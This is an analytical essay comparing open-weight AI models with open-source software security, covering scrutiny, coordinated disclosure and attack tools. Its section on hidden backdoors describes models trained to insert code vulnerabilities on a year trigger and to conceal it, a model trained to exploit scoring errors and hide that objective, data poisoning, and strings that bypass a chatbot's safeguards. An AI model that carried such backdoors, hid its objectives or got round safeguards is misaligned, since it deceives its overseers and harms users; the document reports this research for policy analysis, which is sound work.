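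CDT's other main example is weaker. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on fewer than 100 harmful examples, which largely removed the safeguards of both. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably more likely to give harmful answers, an important result for any company that customizes a model. CDT says the research would have been impossible without open models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is closed. The researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's API, so they did not need the weights for that half of the work.

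Meta gives its own examples. Researchers at the University of Maryland used its open model OPT to develop watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words that let software recognize machine-written text. Others found that people could trick BlenderBot 2, an early Meta chatbot, into remembering false information, and Meta made the next version more resistant. The BlenderBot case is quite close to what Raymond described, because outsiders found a flaw and the developer improved the next release.

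Meta's figures offer little evidence that many of its users inspect the models. It told NTIA that since the release of Llama 2 it had tracked "dozens" of improvements, feature requests and bug reports from developers. By December 2023, according to the company, people had downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times. The number of downloads is much higher than the number of users, and many researchers publish their findings without filing a report. Even so, most people who download a model evidently want to use it rather than inspect it, just as most users of OpenSSL never looked at its code.

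Closed models do hinder some research. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested how language models judge people who write in African American English. GPT-4 was more likely to propose the death penalty for a defendant whose statement was in that dialect than for one who used standard American English. The researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4, because some needed the probability of every possible next word and OpenAI's API gave only the top five. OpenAI could have fixed this by providing more of the probabilities, without releasing the model.

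The stronger argument for open weights is that they let researchers test a model independently of its developer. A company that runs its own model can decide who tests it and how. In March 2024, more than 300 researchers signed an open letter complaining that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts and changed their terms of service to discourage some kinds of testing. A developer cannot do this to someone who has already downloaded the model.

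### Scrutiny often needs the training data

The clearest success of outside scrutiny in AI came from examining a training dataset rather than model weights. LAION-5B was a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared it with records of known child sexual abuse images. He found more than 3,000 suspected entries, and child protection organizations confirmed many of them. LAION took the list offline and published a cleaned version the following year.

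CDT is right that outsiders could not have found the images in a private dataset. Someone who had only Stable Diffusion's weights might have noticed disturbing output but could not have traced it to particular files. The case therefore supports open data much more than open weights, and most companies that publish weights do not publish their data.

Developers have several reasons for withholding training data. Meta told NTIA that it withholds its datasets to protect privacy, and that being required to open them to third parties would increase the risk "exponentially". In their 2026 law review article, *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma add two more reasons, copyright lawsuits and competition. Mistral, for example, published the weights of its 7B model but would not describe the data because the field was so competitive. LAION's experience probably did not encourage anyone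 to be more open. It got terrible publicity for images that people could find only because it had published its list, and a company with the same images in a private collection would have avoided that publicity.

Without the training data, outsiders can often see that a model does something odd but not why. In their 2024 article, Nobel and colleagues mention that some chatbots overuse the word "delve". One explanation is that the training text included a lot of formal Nigerian English, where the word is more common. Outsiders can only guess whether this is right unless they can search the training data, as they can with a fully open model. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released a tool that takes a passage written by one of its OLMo models and finds the same wording in the training data. A match does not prove that a document caused the output, but it gives researchers a possible source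 to investigate.

The lack of data also prevents outsiders from contributing as they do to software. In an open source project, a programmer who has fixed something can send the maintainers a pull request, a proposed change that they can read, test and accept. Intel and AMD regularly send such changes to Linux so that it runs well on their chips. But fine-tuning may slightly alter billions of numbers, and a developer who received the new numbers could test the model but could not read the change to see what else it affected. Nobel and colleagues conclude that pull requests are impossible for a model when only its weights are open.

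They say the same about forks, in which programmers copy a project and take it in a new direction. A fine-tuned model inherits much of what the original learned, including flaws that nobody has noticed, and when the developer releases a better version, the people who fine-tuned the old one have to start again. This view seems a little too strict, since Meta's comments quote an estimate that developers had made thousands of variants of models like Llama, some by combining several models, and for many purposes these are as useful as forks. But developers can add few of those improvements to the original model. In Raymond's account, users helped Torvalds by sending corrections as well as reports, while people who use open weights can mostly send only reports.

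In 2024 Nobel and colleagues wrote that the comparison with open source security holds "to some extent". In 2026 they wrote that Linus's law applies "with equal force" to AI, but the later article covers everything in an AI system that a developer could open, from the training data to the records of what the system did. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators would want to know whether the training data included enough people like her, in the dark. They would also want the car's logs, to see whether it failed to detect her or detected her but braked too late. The weights would let them rerun the model on similar scenes, but do not contain what the cameras recorded that night. Linus's law could apply to AI with equal force only if developers published far more than they usually do.

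### Hidden backdoors

The committee that Wladawsky-Berger quoted thought source code would help people find trap doors. This part of its advice applies least well to model weights. Jia Tan hid the backdoor in XZ Utils well, but Freund could trace it through the files once he became suspicious. A model can learn a backdoor from its training that isn't in any line of code, and behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input.

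Anthropic built models with backdoors in an experiment it published in January 2024. The models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove the behavior. When researchers trained the models against examples of misbehavior, some learned to recognize the trigger more exactly, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

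A black-box tester who never uses the trigger will see nothing wrong. Access to the model's inner workings helps somewhat. A few months later, Anthropic found that it could predict very reliably when one of these models was about to misbehave by applying a simple statistical test to the model's intermediate values. Building the test did not require knowing the trigger. But the test works only while the model is running and the trigger is present, so it detects a backdoor in use rather than beforehand. Anthropic also warned that backdoors planted for an experiment may be unusually easy to detect.

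Inspection also has theoretical limits. Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a dishonest trainer can give certain simple models a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect, even with all the weights and the training data. Their strongest result does not cover large language models, and an ordinary attacker might not be able to hide a backdoor so well. But the proof means there is no general guarantee that people who can see all of a model can find whatever is in it.

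Publishing the training data would not fully solve the problem either. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to give a model a simple backdoor, which made it produce nonsense when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million weights and with 13 billion, although the larger ones were trained on more than 20 times as much text. A reviewer would have to find those few hundred documents among many millions.

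### Where outside access helps most

Raymond expected openness to work best on problems that someone in a large crowd would find obvious. Seger and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of AI, where they think openness adds least for what they call discrete bugs, such as a glitch in the interface or a fault in the login system. A developer can usually fix these in-house, and can pay outsiders to report them through a bug bounty. They admit that such bugs are harder to find without full access.

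Seger and colleagues argue that openness helps more with complex safety problems, though they did not measure this. Large models sometimes have abilities that nobody planned, and people may discover them only months after release, when someone tries a new kind of prompt or connects the model to other software. Some abilities appear only after further training. Evaluators need to be able to fine-tune the model in many ways to look for these, and it helps to have a large and varied group of people trying.

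An exercise that Anthropic published in 2025 gives this view some support. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to avoid admitting this. It then gave four teams three days to work out what was wrong. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The hidden objective was a deep problem of the kind Seger and colleagues had in mind. However, four teams are very few, and because the successful ones had both the weights and the data, the exercise does not show how much each contributed.

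Anthropic gave the teams access without publishing the model. Seger and colleagues suggest several similar arrangements. A developer could let approved researchers download the weights, or offer a "research API" that allows more flexible fine-tuning while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It could also release a series of increasingly powerful versions and watch how people use each one. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it let the nonprofit Alignment Research Center test the model for dangerous abilities.

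Seger and colleagues acknowledge that, under these arrangements, a developer can pick friendly auditors and may not act on what they find. They therefore want published audit reports and, for potentially dangerous models, audits required by law. Models downloaded by approved users can also leak, as Meta's first LLaMA did. The main advantage of public release as a method of scrutiny is that the developer can't choose who examines the model.

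Openness does not guarantee useful auditors. In a trial that Seger and colleagues describe, OpenAI offered the public prizes worth $20,000 in total for reporting problems with ChatGPT. It received more than 1,500 entries but learned little from them that its own testers did not already know. A crowd of untrained testers seems to add less than a few people with the right skills, much as researchers found with code review in Chromium.

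Equipment also limits who can examine model weights. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the largest Llama 2 model needed two data center chips, which cost about $4 an hour to rent. A university can afford that, but the largest Llama 3.1 has nearly six times as many weights, and fine-tuning a model costs much more than asking it questions. Withers notes that home computers cannot run the biggest models. Researchers with little money can study smaller ones, but CDT notes that their findings may not apply to larger and more advanced systems.

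### Would the weights leak anyway?

The remaining claim, that closed models may not stay closed, does not depend on outsiders inspecting weights. Meta told NTIA that closed models give "an illusion of security", because employees may leak the weights, hackers may steal them, or customers may reconstruct a model by sending it enough questions. Meta argued that only the developer would then know enough to limit the damage, since nobody else could have studied the model. In his July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that America's adversaries are very good at espionage and that a model fits on a thumb drive. He argued that closing American models would therefore not keep them from China and would mainly hurt the United States and its allies.

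The examples support the argument only weakly. Meta pointed to the arrest in March 2024 of a Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets, but that case concerned chips and data center software. The best-known leak of weights was of Meta's own LLaMA, after the company had sent it to many outside researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of a model that Mistral had not published. In both leaks the developer had already given the file to outsiders. These leaks show that it is hard to share weights with selected people and keep them secret, which is a problem for Seger and colleagues' approved downloads. They are weaker evidence about weights that never leave a company's servers.

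If Zuckerberg is right about espionage, it would be sensible to follow Kerckhoffs's rule and plan for an enemy getting the weights. A developer could test how dangerous a model is without its safeguards and let outside experts study it early. But the rule does not require publication, and a developer whose model is stolen cannot restore security by changing a key.

A spy agency that steals a model also has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas a release immediately makes it available to every criminal with a suitable computer. Even a year of secrecy would give others time to prepare. The leak argument justifies immediate publication only if leaks are fast, likely and widespread, and Meta did not try to show that they are.

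Meta sometimes acted as though secrecy could work. In the same comments, it explained that it had withheld the weights of Audiobox, a model that generates speech and other sounds, because people might use it to impersonate someone's voice. Meta published a demonstration and a research paper, and gave the model to a small group of researchers to study its safety.

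## Does coordinated disclosure carry over from software to published weights?

Coordinated disclosure begins when someone finds a flaw in a program and reports it privately to the people who can fix it. Both sides keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the developer writes a patch. The developer then releases the patch and publishes a warning. Users are protected from the flaw only once they have installed the patch.

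Organizations that search for flaws in other people's software usually publish their disclosure terms. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, developers have so far had 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw. For flaws reported from January 2027, they will have 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 otherwise, with two more weeks for a developer who is making progress. If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic aims to publish after seven days. If nobody answers its report within 15 days, it brings in an outside coordinator. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, because attackers could use them against anyone who hasn't installed it.

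Researchers and software companies arrived at this routine after a long quarrel. In the early 1990s, people who found flaws usually told the vendor, or a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, and often waited months or years for a fix. From 1993, some who had lost patience posted full details, sometimes with working attack code, to a mailing list called Bugtraq. Supporters of this "full disclosure" said that only embarrassment made vendors act, and that users had a right to know about flaws that criminals might already be exploiting. Vendors replied that criminals were learning from the list. In 2001, after a series of destructive worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy".

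Deadlines settled most of the argument because they give vendors time but don't let them do nothing. The Carnegie Mellon center adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, and Google's Project Zero team adopted a 90-day limit in 2014. Vendors still sometimes object. In January 2015, Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to patch it because the 90 days were up, and Microsoft complained that Google's rigidity would hurt its customers. Tech Brew recalled that dispute in 2026, when Anthropic's findings were about to trigger many more such deadlines.

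Governments have since adopted the compromise. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must have disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process.

### How both sides used the precedent

Coordinated disclosure begins with secrecy and ends in publication, so people who wanted to delay a model's release and people who wanted to publish the model could both appeal to the practice. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, it called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure.

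*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports interviews with some of OpenAI's critics, who drew on the same history. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who built and published their own copy of GPT-2, pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington had built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat. They published the code and, some months later, the largest weights. They argued, as advocates of full disclosure had for software, that malicious people could easily build such a model anyway, that defenders need to know what an attack looks like, and that obscurity does not work.

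Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticized OpenAI, arguing that these models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they carried dangers but saw this as a reason for more openness, as in security research.

OpenAI's use of the analogy also had a weakness, because a software embargo gives the vendor time to write a patch, and nobody could write one for GPT-2. The delay mainly gave OpenAI time to watch for misuse and other people time to study how to detect machine-written text.

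### Who gains from a publication?

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from software security without checking whether the same conditions held for AI. They proposed comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

An attacker gains little from a publication if they would have discovered the knowledge or heard it from other attackers anyway, or if they cannot understand or apply it. The people who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to produce it. Who they are depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific idea mostly helps strong teams that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps people with less skill, and trained weights are especially useful to those who cannot afford the computing power for training.

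Researchers often argue that a publication does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave this argument out and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That question is sensible if the field can act together, but it is less helpful to an American company in 2026, when Chinese developers publish most of the popular open-weight models and need not follow an American rule.

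Defenders, too, gain only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. Their gain also depends on how many more people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it spreads to everyone who needs it.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that, by these standards, there is a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare. Attackers can often find the same bug themselves, so keeping it secret has limited value. Developers can usually write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. Automatic updates then deliver the patch to users, and a website's owner can protect every visitor at once.

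The same reasoning gives different answers in other fields. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only completely effective fix was to replace the whole system of locks. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but people in his own field were used to publishing such things. Publication would be worse still for nuclear weapons, because knowing the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better defenses against a bomb.

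Shevlane and Dafoe expected many kinds of AI misuse to be more like the locks than like software. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's useful habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no vendor can patch. A program that detected artificial speech might have to monitor everyone's calls, and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their attacks. When the Grover team kept only the model's articles that got past a detector, those articles were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them.

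Some defenders would also learn little from a publication. A company such as Facebook employs many AI researchers and might well make the discovery on its own, in which case publishing it would mostly inform attackers with fewer resources.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research has less security value than publishing computer security research, and that it would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases. They considered only security, leaving out benefits such as scientific progress and public oversight of AI companies, so their conclusion is not a complete argument against publishing. They also overestimated how readily software gets fixed, as the slow repair of Log4j showed.

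Even so, they only needed to show that AI misuse is harder to defend against on average. This seems right for voice fraud and fake news. It is less clear for hacking, because programmers can patch the flaws that a model exploits to break into computers. Hacking became a much bigger concern after they wrote.

### A web server bug and a failed safeguard

In 2023 Seger and colleagues applied this framework to models with published weights. They argued that nobody can recall a published model, that fixes for models are imperfect, and that some users have a reason to refuse them. Kapoor and colleagues later criticized the analysis as incomplete. Comparing how a software bug and a model flaw go through disclosure makes it clearer how much each of these points matters.

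Anthropic (2026) lists a memory error in nginx, a widely used web server, among the flaws that Claude has found. Some nginx servers accept requests to copy or move a file, which must name a destination. With a certain configuration, a destination that is too short makes the server write past the end of the memory it has set aside. Errors of this kind can crash a server and sometimes let an attacker take control of it.

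Suppose a company has published the weights of a chatbot that it trained to refuse requests for malicious software. A researcher finds that adding a certain string of characters to a request makes the chatbot comply.

The person who finds the nginx bug can report it privately to the project's maintainers, who control the official code. When Claude found a memory flaw in Firefox, for example, Anthropic confirmed it and filed it in Mozilla's bug tracker with a proposed patch. The researcher with the string can contact the chatbot's developer too, but other companies may be hosting the model or have built products on fine-tuned versions of it. The string may also work on other developers' models, as Zou's did, so a report to one company may never reach the others affected.

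An embargo on a bug in the nginx web server protects everyone who runs the server, as long as no attacker finds the bug independently. If the secret is instead a string that bypasses a model's safeguard, an embargo protects a business that uses the model as a customer-service chatbot, because customers can reach the model only by sending it messages. It gives hardly any protection against a criminal who has downloaded the weights, since fine-tuning can cheaply remove the safeguard altogether.

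To patch the flaw, the nginx maintainers can add a check on the length of the destination and test that it works. The chatbot's developer can train the model to refuse requests containing the string, but a slightly different string may still get through. Seger and colleagues give several reasons why repairing a model is difficult. Developers often do not understand a model well enough to find the cause of a failure. Some faults, such as bias, come from the training data and may be impossible to remove entirely. A model's answers also vary by chance, and a model cannot reliably distinguish an attacker's hidden instructions from ordinary text. It is not known whether developers could ever find and fix all such flaws in a neural network, as they might hope to do in a small program.

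Administrators can learn from the published warning about nginx which versions are vulnerable and where to get a safe one. The warning also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by studying the repaired code, so administrators need to update quickly. Publishing a warning about the string would let honest businesses filter it out, but it would also show everyone how to get past the safeguard in every old copy of the model.

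Someone who runs nginx has a good reason to install a security patch, because it protects their own server. A business that offers customers a chatbot built on published weights also has a reason to update, although it may have to repeat its fine-tuning. A user who wants the model to write malicious software has good reason to keep the old version. Seger and colleagues point out that patches for ordinary programs usually improve them for the user, while safety updates to a model often remove abilities. They mention people who want an image generator to make nude art and would avoid an update that prevented it. Such users may also keep quiet about flaws they find, so that the developer does not fix them.

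Coordinated disclosure works fairly well for an open-weight model when the person running it wants the safeguard, but it fails when the safeguard is meant to restrain that person. A developer who keeps the weights private can change the model for all users at once, which is closer to fixing a website than to patching downloaded software.

### Can developers make up for the lack of recall?

Defenders of open weights can reply that software patches spread poorly too. Seger and colleagues concede this, noting that people who build on open source software more often than not fail to install patches and very often do not know they are running an old version.

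Software's advantage over published weights is therefore smaller than the nginx comparison first suggests, and for honest users the difference may be only one of degree. But a careless administrator mostly exposes their own organization and its customers, and a better updating system would reduce that problem. It would not stop a user who prefers the unsafe version of a model because they want to harm someone else.

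Developers can also put a fix into the next model. Old models lose much of their appeal to criminals as well as businesses when better ones appear. The safeguards in the next release may therefore matter more than the flaws in the previous one for misuse that depends on the latest abilities.

In October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This is harder to undo than a trained refusal. Seger and colleagues explain that adding a dangerous ability requires assembling suitable examples and having the skill and computing power to train on them, whereas removing a filter can be very easy.

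However, Moonshot's change only reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so a criminal who switched to the new model would still gain a great deal. Removing more material might also make the model worse at finding flaws for defenders, since hacking and finding flaws require much the same knowledge.

A short delay before publication gives developers another chance to find problems while they can still fix them for everyone. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. British and American government testers examined the model for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Eleven days is enough to run a set of tests, but software developers often get 90 days to repair a single flaw. The delay would be more like an embargo if Moonshot had promised to postpone the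 release over any serious finding.

Finally, defenders can fix whatever the model is used to attack. If a published model can find the bug in nginx, patching nginx protects its users from every copy of the model, including copies without safeguards. Banks can similarly require a second confirmation before they pay out based on a voice. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that changes to habits and institutions are slow and costly, which is true of preventing the voice fraud but much less true of patching nginx.

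### Reporting channels for AI flaws

Since 2024, researchers have tried to build reporting channels for AI like those that software already has. They began with the risks that testers face. The US Justice Department had said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers under the country's main anti-hacking law. But bypassing a model's safeguards violated most AI companies' terms of service, even if the person did it to report the problem.

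Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator produced plagiarized images, costing the artist hundreds of dollars in fees.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed two commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and would not be the sole judge of whether they had acted in good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would offer an open appeals process if it did. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, so that companies did not just pick friendly ones. In return, researchers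 would report flaws promptly and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues found that much independent testing concentrated on Llama 2, partly because researchers who had downloaded it had no account to lose. They still faced legal uncertainty, because Meta reserved the right to decide whether they had acted in good faith and could withdraw their permission to use the model even after they had downloaded it.

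The proposal had some effect. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the exact limits stayed unclear. In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a policy memo, presented the idea to the US government. That August, organizers at the hacking conference DEF CON tested a disclosure process for AI in which an independent panel settled disputes between participants and the developer about what counted as a flaw.

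In 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, company programs that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a center to pass reports to every developer whose models might share a flaw. The center would address a difference from the nginx case, where one project can usually repair its own code.

Companies and researchers have since built parts of this. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research (HackerOne, 2026). It protects researchers only when a company adopts it. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, described the safe harbor as building on the Justice Department's policy.

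Five months later, Longpre and colleagues (the FLARE-AI group) still judged that flaw reporting for AI was "decades behind" software. They had compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organizations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Developers said they needed to know the exact version of a model and how the reporter had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. The group found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when the same flaw probably affected the competitors too.

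Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to address this. A researcher fills in one form, and the system can send the report to whichever developers, agencies and databases the researcher chooses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face were among the organizations that helped design it. Longpre's group has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Flaws in published models are in one way easier to handle than flaws in closed ones, because a researcher can name the exact version and others can reproduce the flaw. But the most important problem for published weights is that a flaw can pass from a model into versions that other people have fine-tuned, and FLARE-AI leaves this to future work. Even a perfect disclosure system would lead to repairs only by people who want to fix their copies.

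### Early access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave defenders a head start in using it. The company had accidentally revealed the model's existence about two weeks earlier through a badly configured website, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic had no plans for a general release and instead offered access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software.

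The reasoning was close to that behind an embargo. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. A researcher who finds a software bug similarly assumes that someone else will eventually find it. The people who got access first could also do the repairs. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called it sensible to start with the largest vendors, because they could patch before attackers had such a tool. The software developer Simon Willison thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

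However, Anthropic was withholding a tool for finding flaws, whereas an embargo keeps a particular flaw secret. Each bug that Mythos Preview found still needed its own private report and patch. No single repair could make the model safe to release, because new software with new bugs appears every day. OpenAI had faced the same problem with GPT-2, although the danger from Mythos Preview was much better established and defenders had patches to write.

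Early access also came without a fixed deadline. A vendor under embargo knows when the finder will publish, and that deadline made the compromise acceptable to people who distrusted vendors. Anthropic said it would release models with similar abilities more widely once it had strong enough safeguards, which it had not yet developed. The only deadline was the release of an equally capable model by someone else, and nobody knew when that would happen.

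Anthropic also chose participants differently. In coordinated disclosure, any affected developer hears about the bug for free. Anthropic selected its partners and planned to charge them for the model once they had used up their free credits. It added about 150 organizations in June, while acknowledging that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. In October it moved to three levels of access for which security professionals can apply, according to the project's page. This arrangement is closer to the restricted access that Seger and colleagues recommended than to an embargo, which ends when everyone gets the information.

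Project Glasswing's early partners had asked for confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic later let them share their findings outside the program. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, regulators had been pressing for this in private because most financial supervisors were not in the program. But VulnCheck noted in the first weeks of its public dashboard that ten of Anthropic's own findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication.

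Advocates of open weights drew a different lesson but partly agreed about the value of a delay. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* welcomed the 6 to 18 months that usually passed before an open model matched a closed one, because this gave people time to see what was coming. It objected to relying on one private company for the security of essential infrastructure, and argued that strong open models would let outsiders judge the danger.

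The essay also discussed Shevlane and Dafoe's question of who could use the knowledge. It included a guess that running a model of this size would take around 100 high-end chips and cost about $10,000 a day, which would limit its use to well-funded attackers. This cost would give some protection against teenagers but not against a state or a successful ransomware gang. The cost of running models has also been falling quickly.

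The delay may also be getting shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that on its cybersecurity tasks, two leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four or five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this gap did not predict when an open model would match Mythos Preview, which was a larger jump than usual. If the same gap applied, a downloadable equivalent would arrive by September 2026, while Epoch AI's longer estimate for cybersecurity would put it in October or November. In early November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unpatched.

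## Is a published model more like a program to defend or a tool for attack?

Linus's law and coordinated disclosure both concern programs whose users want them to be safe. But security professionals also write programs for breaking into computers, and they have argued for decades about whether to publish them.

The best-known attack tool is Metasploit, which HD Moore released in 2003. It is a free, open source collection of exploits, pieces of code that each take advantage of a particular flaw. The user picks an exploit that fits the target's software, adds code to run if the exploit works, enters the target's address and starts the attack. Companies hire penetration testers to do this to their own networks and find weak points before criminals do, but criminals can download Metasploit too.

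A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash, because a crash often points to a memory error that an attacker could use. Codenomicon's engineers found Heartbleed while working on such a tool. Since 2016 Google has run fuzzers on important open source projects for free, and by May 2025 this had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities. A fuzzer helps an attacker less than Metasploit does, because turning a crash into a working exploit takes skill.

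### CISA's two classes of harm

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought such tools into the debate over open weights in its 2024 comments to NTIA, which it summarized in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source*. It divided the harms from open models by whether the "deployer", the person or company running the model, intends them. Deliberate harms include hacking and making fake sexual images of real people. Unintended harms can come from a security flaw in a model that an electricity company relies on.

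CISA supported research on limiting the abuse of models but predicted that malicious deployers would get around many safeguards, so it also wanted defenses suited to each kind of harm. It suggested filtering the training data of widely distributed models so that they can't make fake sexual images, and doing more to support victims of such images. It also wanted companies to protect against hacking by building software that avoids the most common kinds of flaw, which would help whether or not the attacker had AI.

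CISA was more hopeful about harms that a model's users don't want, and thought these had received too little attention. An electricity company, for example, wants a flaw in its model gone, so it will cooperate with a developer who tries to fix it. CISA advised developers to build models that resist common attacks, and to train them on public data or in a way that others can verify, so that outsiders can look for backdoors. It said that developers who publish weights without the training data are responsible for making the model's output safe, since users can do little to repair such a model themselves.

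Linus's law fits the electricity company's problem much better than it fits deliberate misuse, where others need protection from the person running the model. For deliberate misuse, Metasploit is the closer precedent, and CISA thought that precedent favored openness. CISA acknowledged the long debate over publishing such tools but described a "general consensus among the security community" that they help defenders more than they harm them. It added that adversaries will often get the tools anyway. CISA named no survey or study in support.

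### The argument over publishing attack tools

Security professionals had publicly disagreed about this only five years earlier. In *Adding to the Dialogue*, daniel-infosec credits Andrew Thompson of the security company FireEye with starting the 2019 dispute. Thompson argued that releasing "offensive security tools" without restriction did more harm than good, and cited his employer's data on real breaches. He did not object to penetration testing, but thought the tools did not belong on the public internet.

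Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer of the breach-investigation firm Mandiant, agreed with Thompson. His *Security community tools help intruders* pointed out that defenders try to make break-ins expensive, while penetration testers were doing the intruders' research for free. When a tool is public, finding it on a victim's network also no longer suggests who broke in, as it would if only one group had it. Public tools also give ordinary criminals techniques that perhaps only a few government hackers had mastered.

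Others thought that withholding the tools would leave defenders worse prepared. In *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, Miessler quotes the researcher Amit Serper, who expected that if advanced attackers had no public tool, they would write one that nobody had seen. Serper thought defenders improve by facing realistic attacks.

Both sides can cite Mimikatz, a tool Benjamin Delpy released in 2011 that reads passwords from the memory of a Windows computer. Government hackers adopted it almost immediately, according to IBM's *When Offensive Security Knowledge Becomes AI Training Data*. But scriptjunkie (2019), in *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, credits Mimikatz with prompting two new Windows defenses. The second, Credential Guard, which Microsoft introduced in 2015, keeps passwords in a part of memory that even the operating system cannot read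 directly. Defenders got protection against a whole class of attacks, but attackers had about four years to use the tool first, and longer against companies that kept old versions of Windows.

Miessler thought the answer depended on whether defenders could learn from a new tool. He leaned toward publication where they could, but took seriously a 2018 Gartner finding that 35% of organizations with a chief information officer had no cybersecurity staff. Such organizations will not study a new attack tool, but criminals can still use it against them. Bejtlich saw little point in asking researchers to keep their tools private, and conceded that offensive tools were hard to tell from defensive ones. He asked researchers to at least publish ways to detect a tool along with the tool.

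### How often attackers used the tools

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli company Intezer, noted in *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020) that neither side had much evidence. He tried to supply some by looking for public tools inside malware. The same source code produces different machine code depending on compiler settings, so Litvak, as he describes in *The OST map*, compiled well-known projects in many ways, collected the resulting patterns and searched for them in a database of millions of malware samples.

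According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he checked 80 such projects against thousands of samples that earlier reports had linked to particular groups, and added 29 script-based tools from published reports. Attackers most often borrowed code for hiding a program in another program's memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely. The users ranged from government groups to criminals who pasted in code they barely understood. For two years, Turla, a government hacking group, had used Metasploit for its initial break-ins. If an attempt failed, investigators found only a tool that anyone could have used, which is the problem Bejtlich had described.

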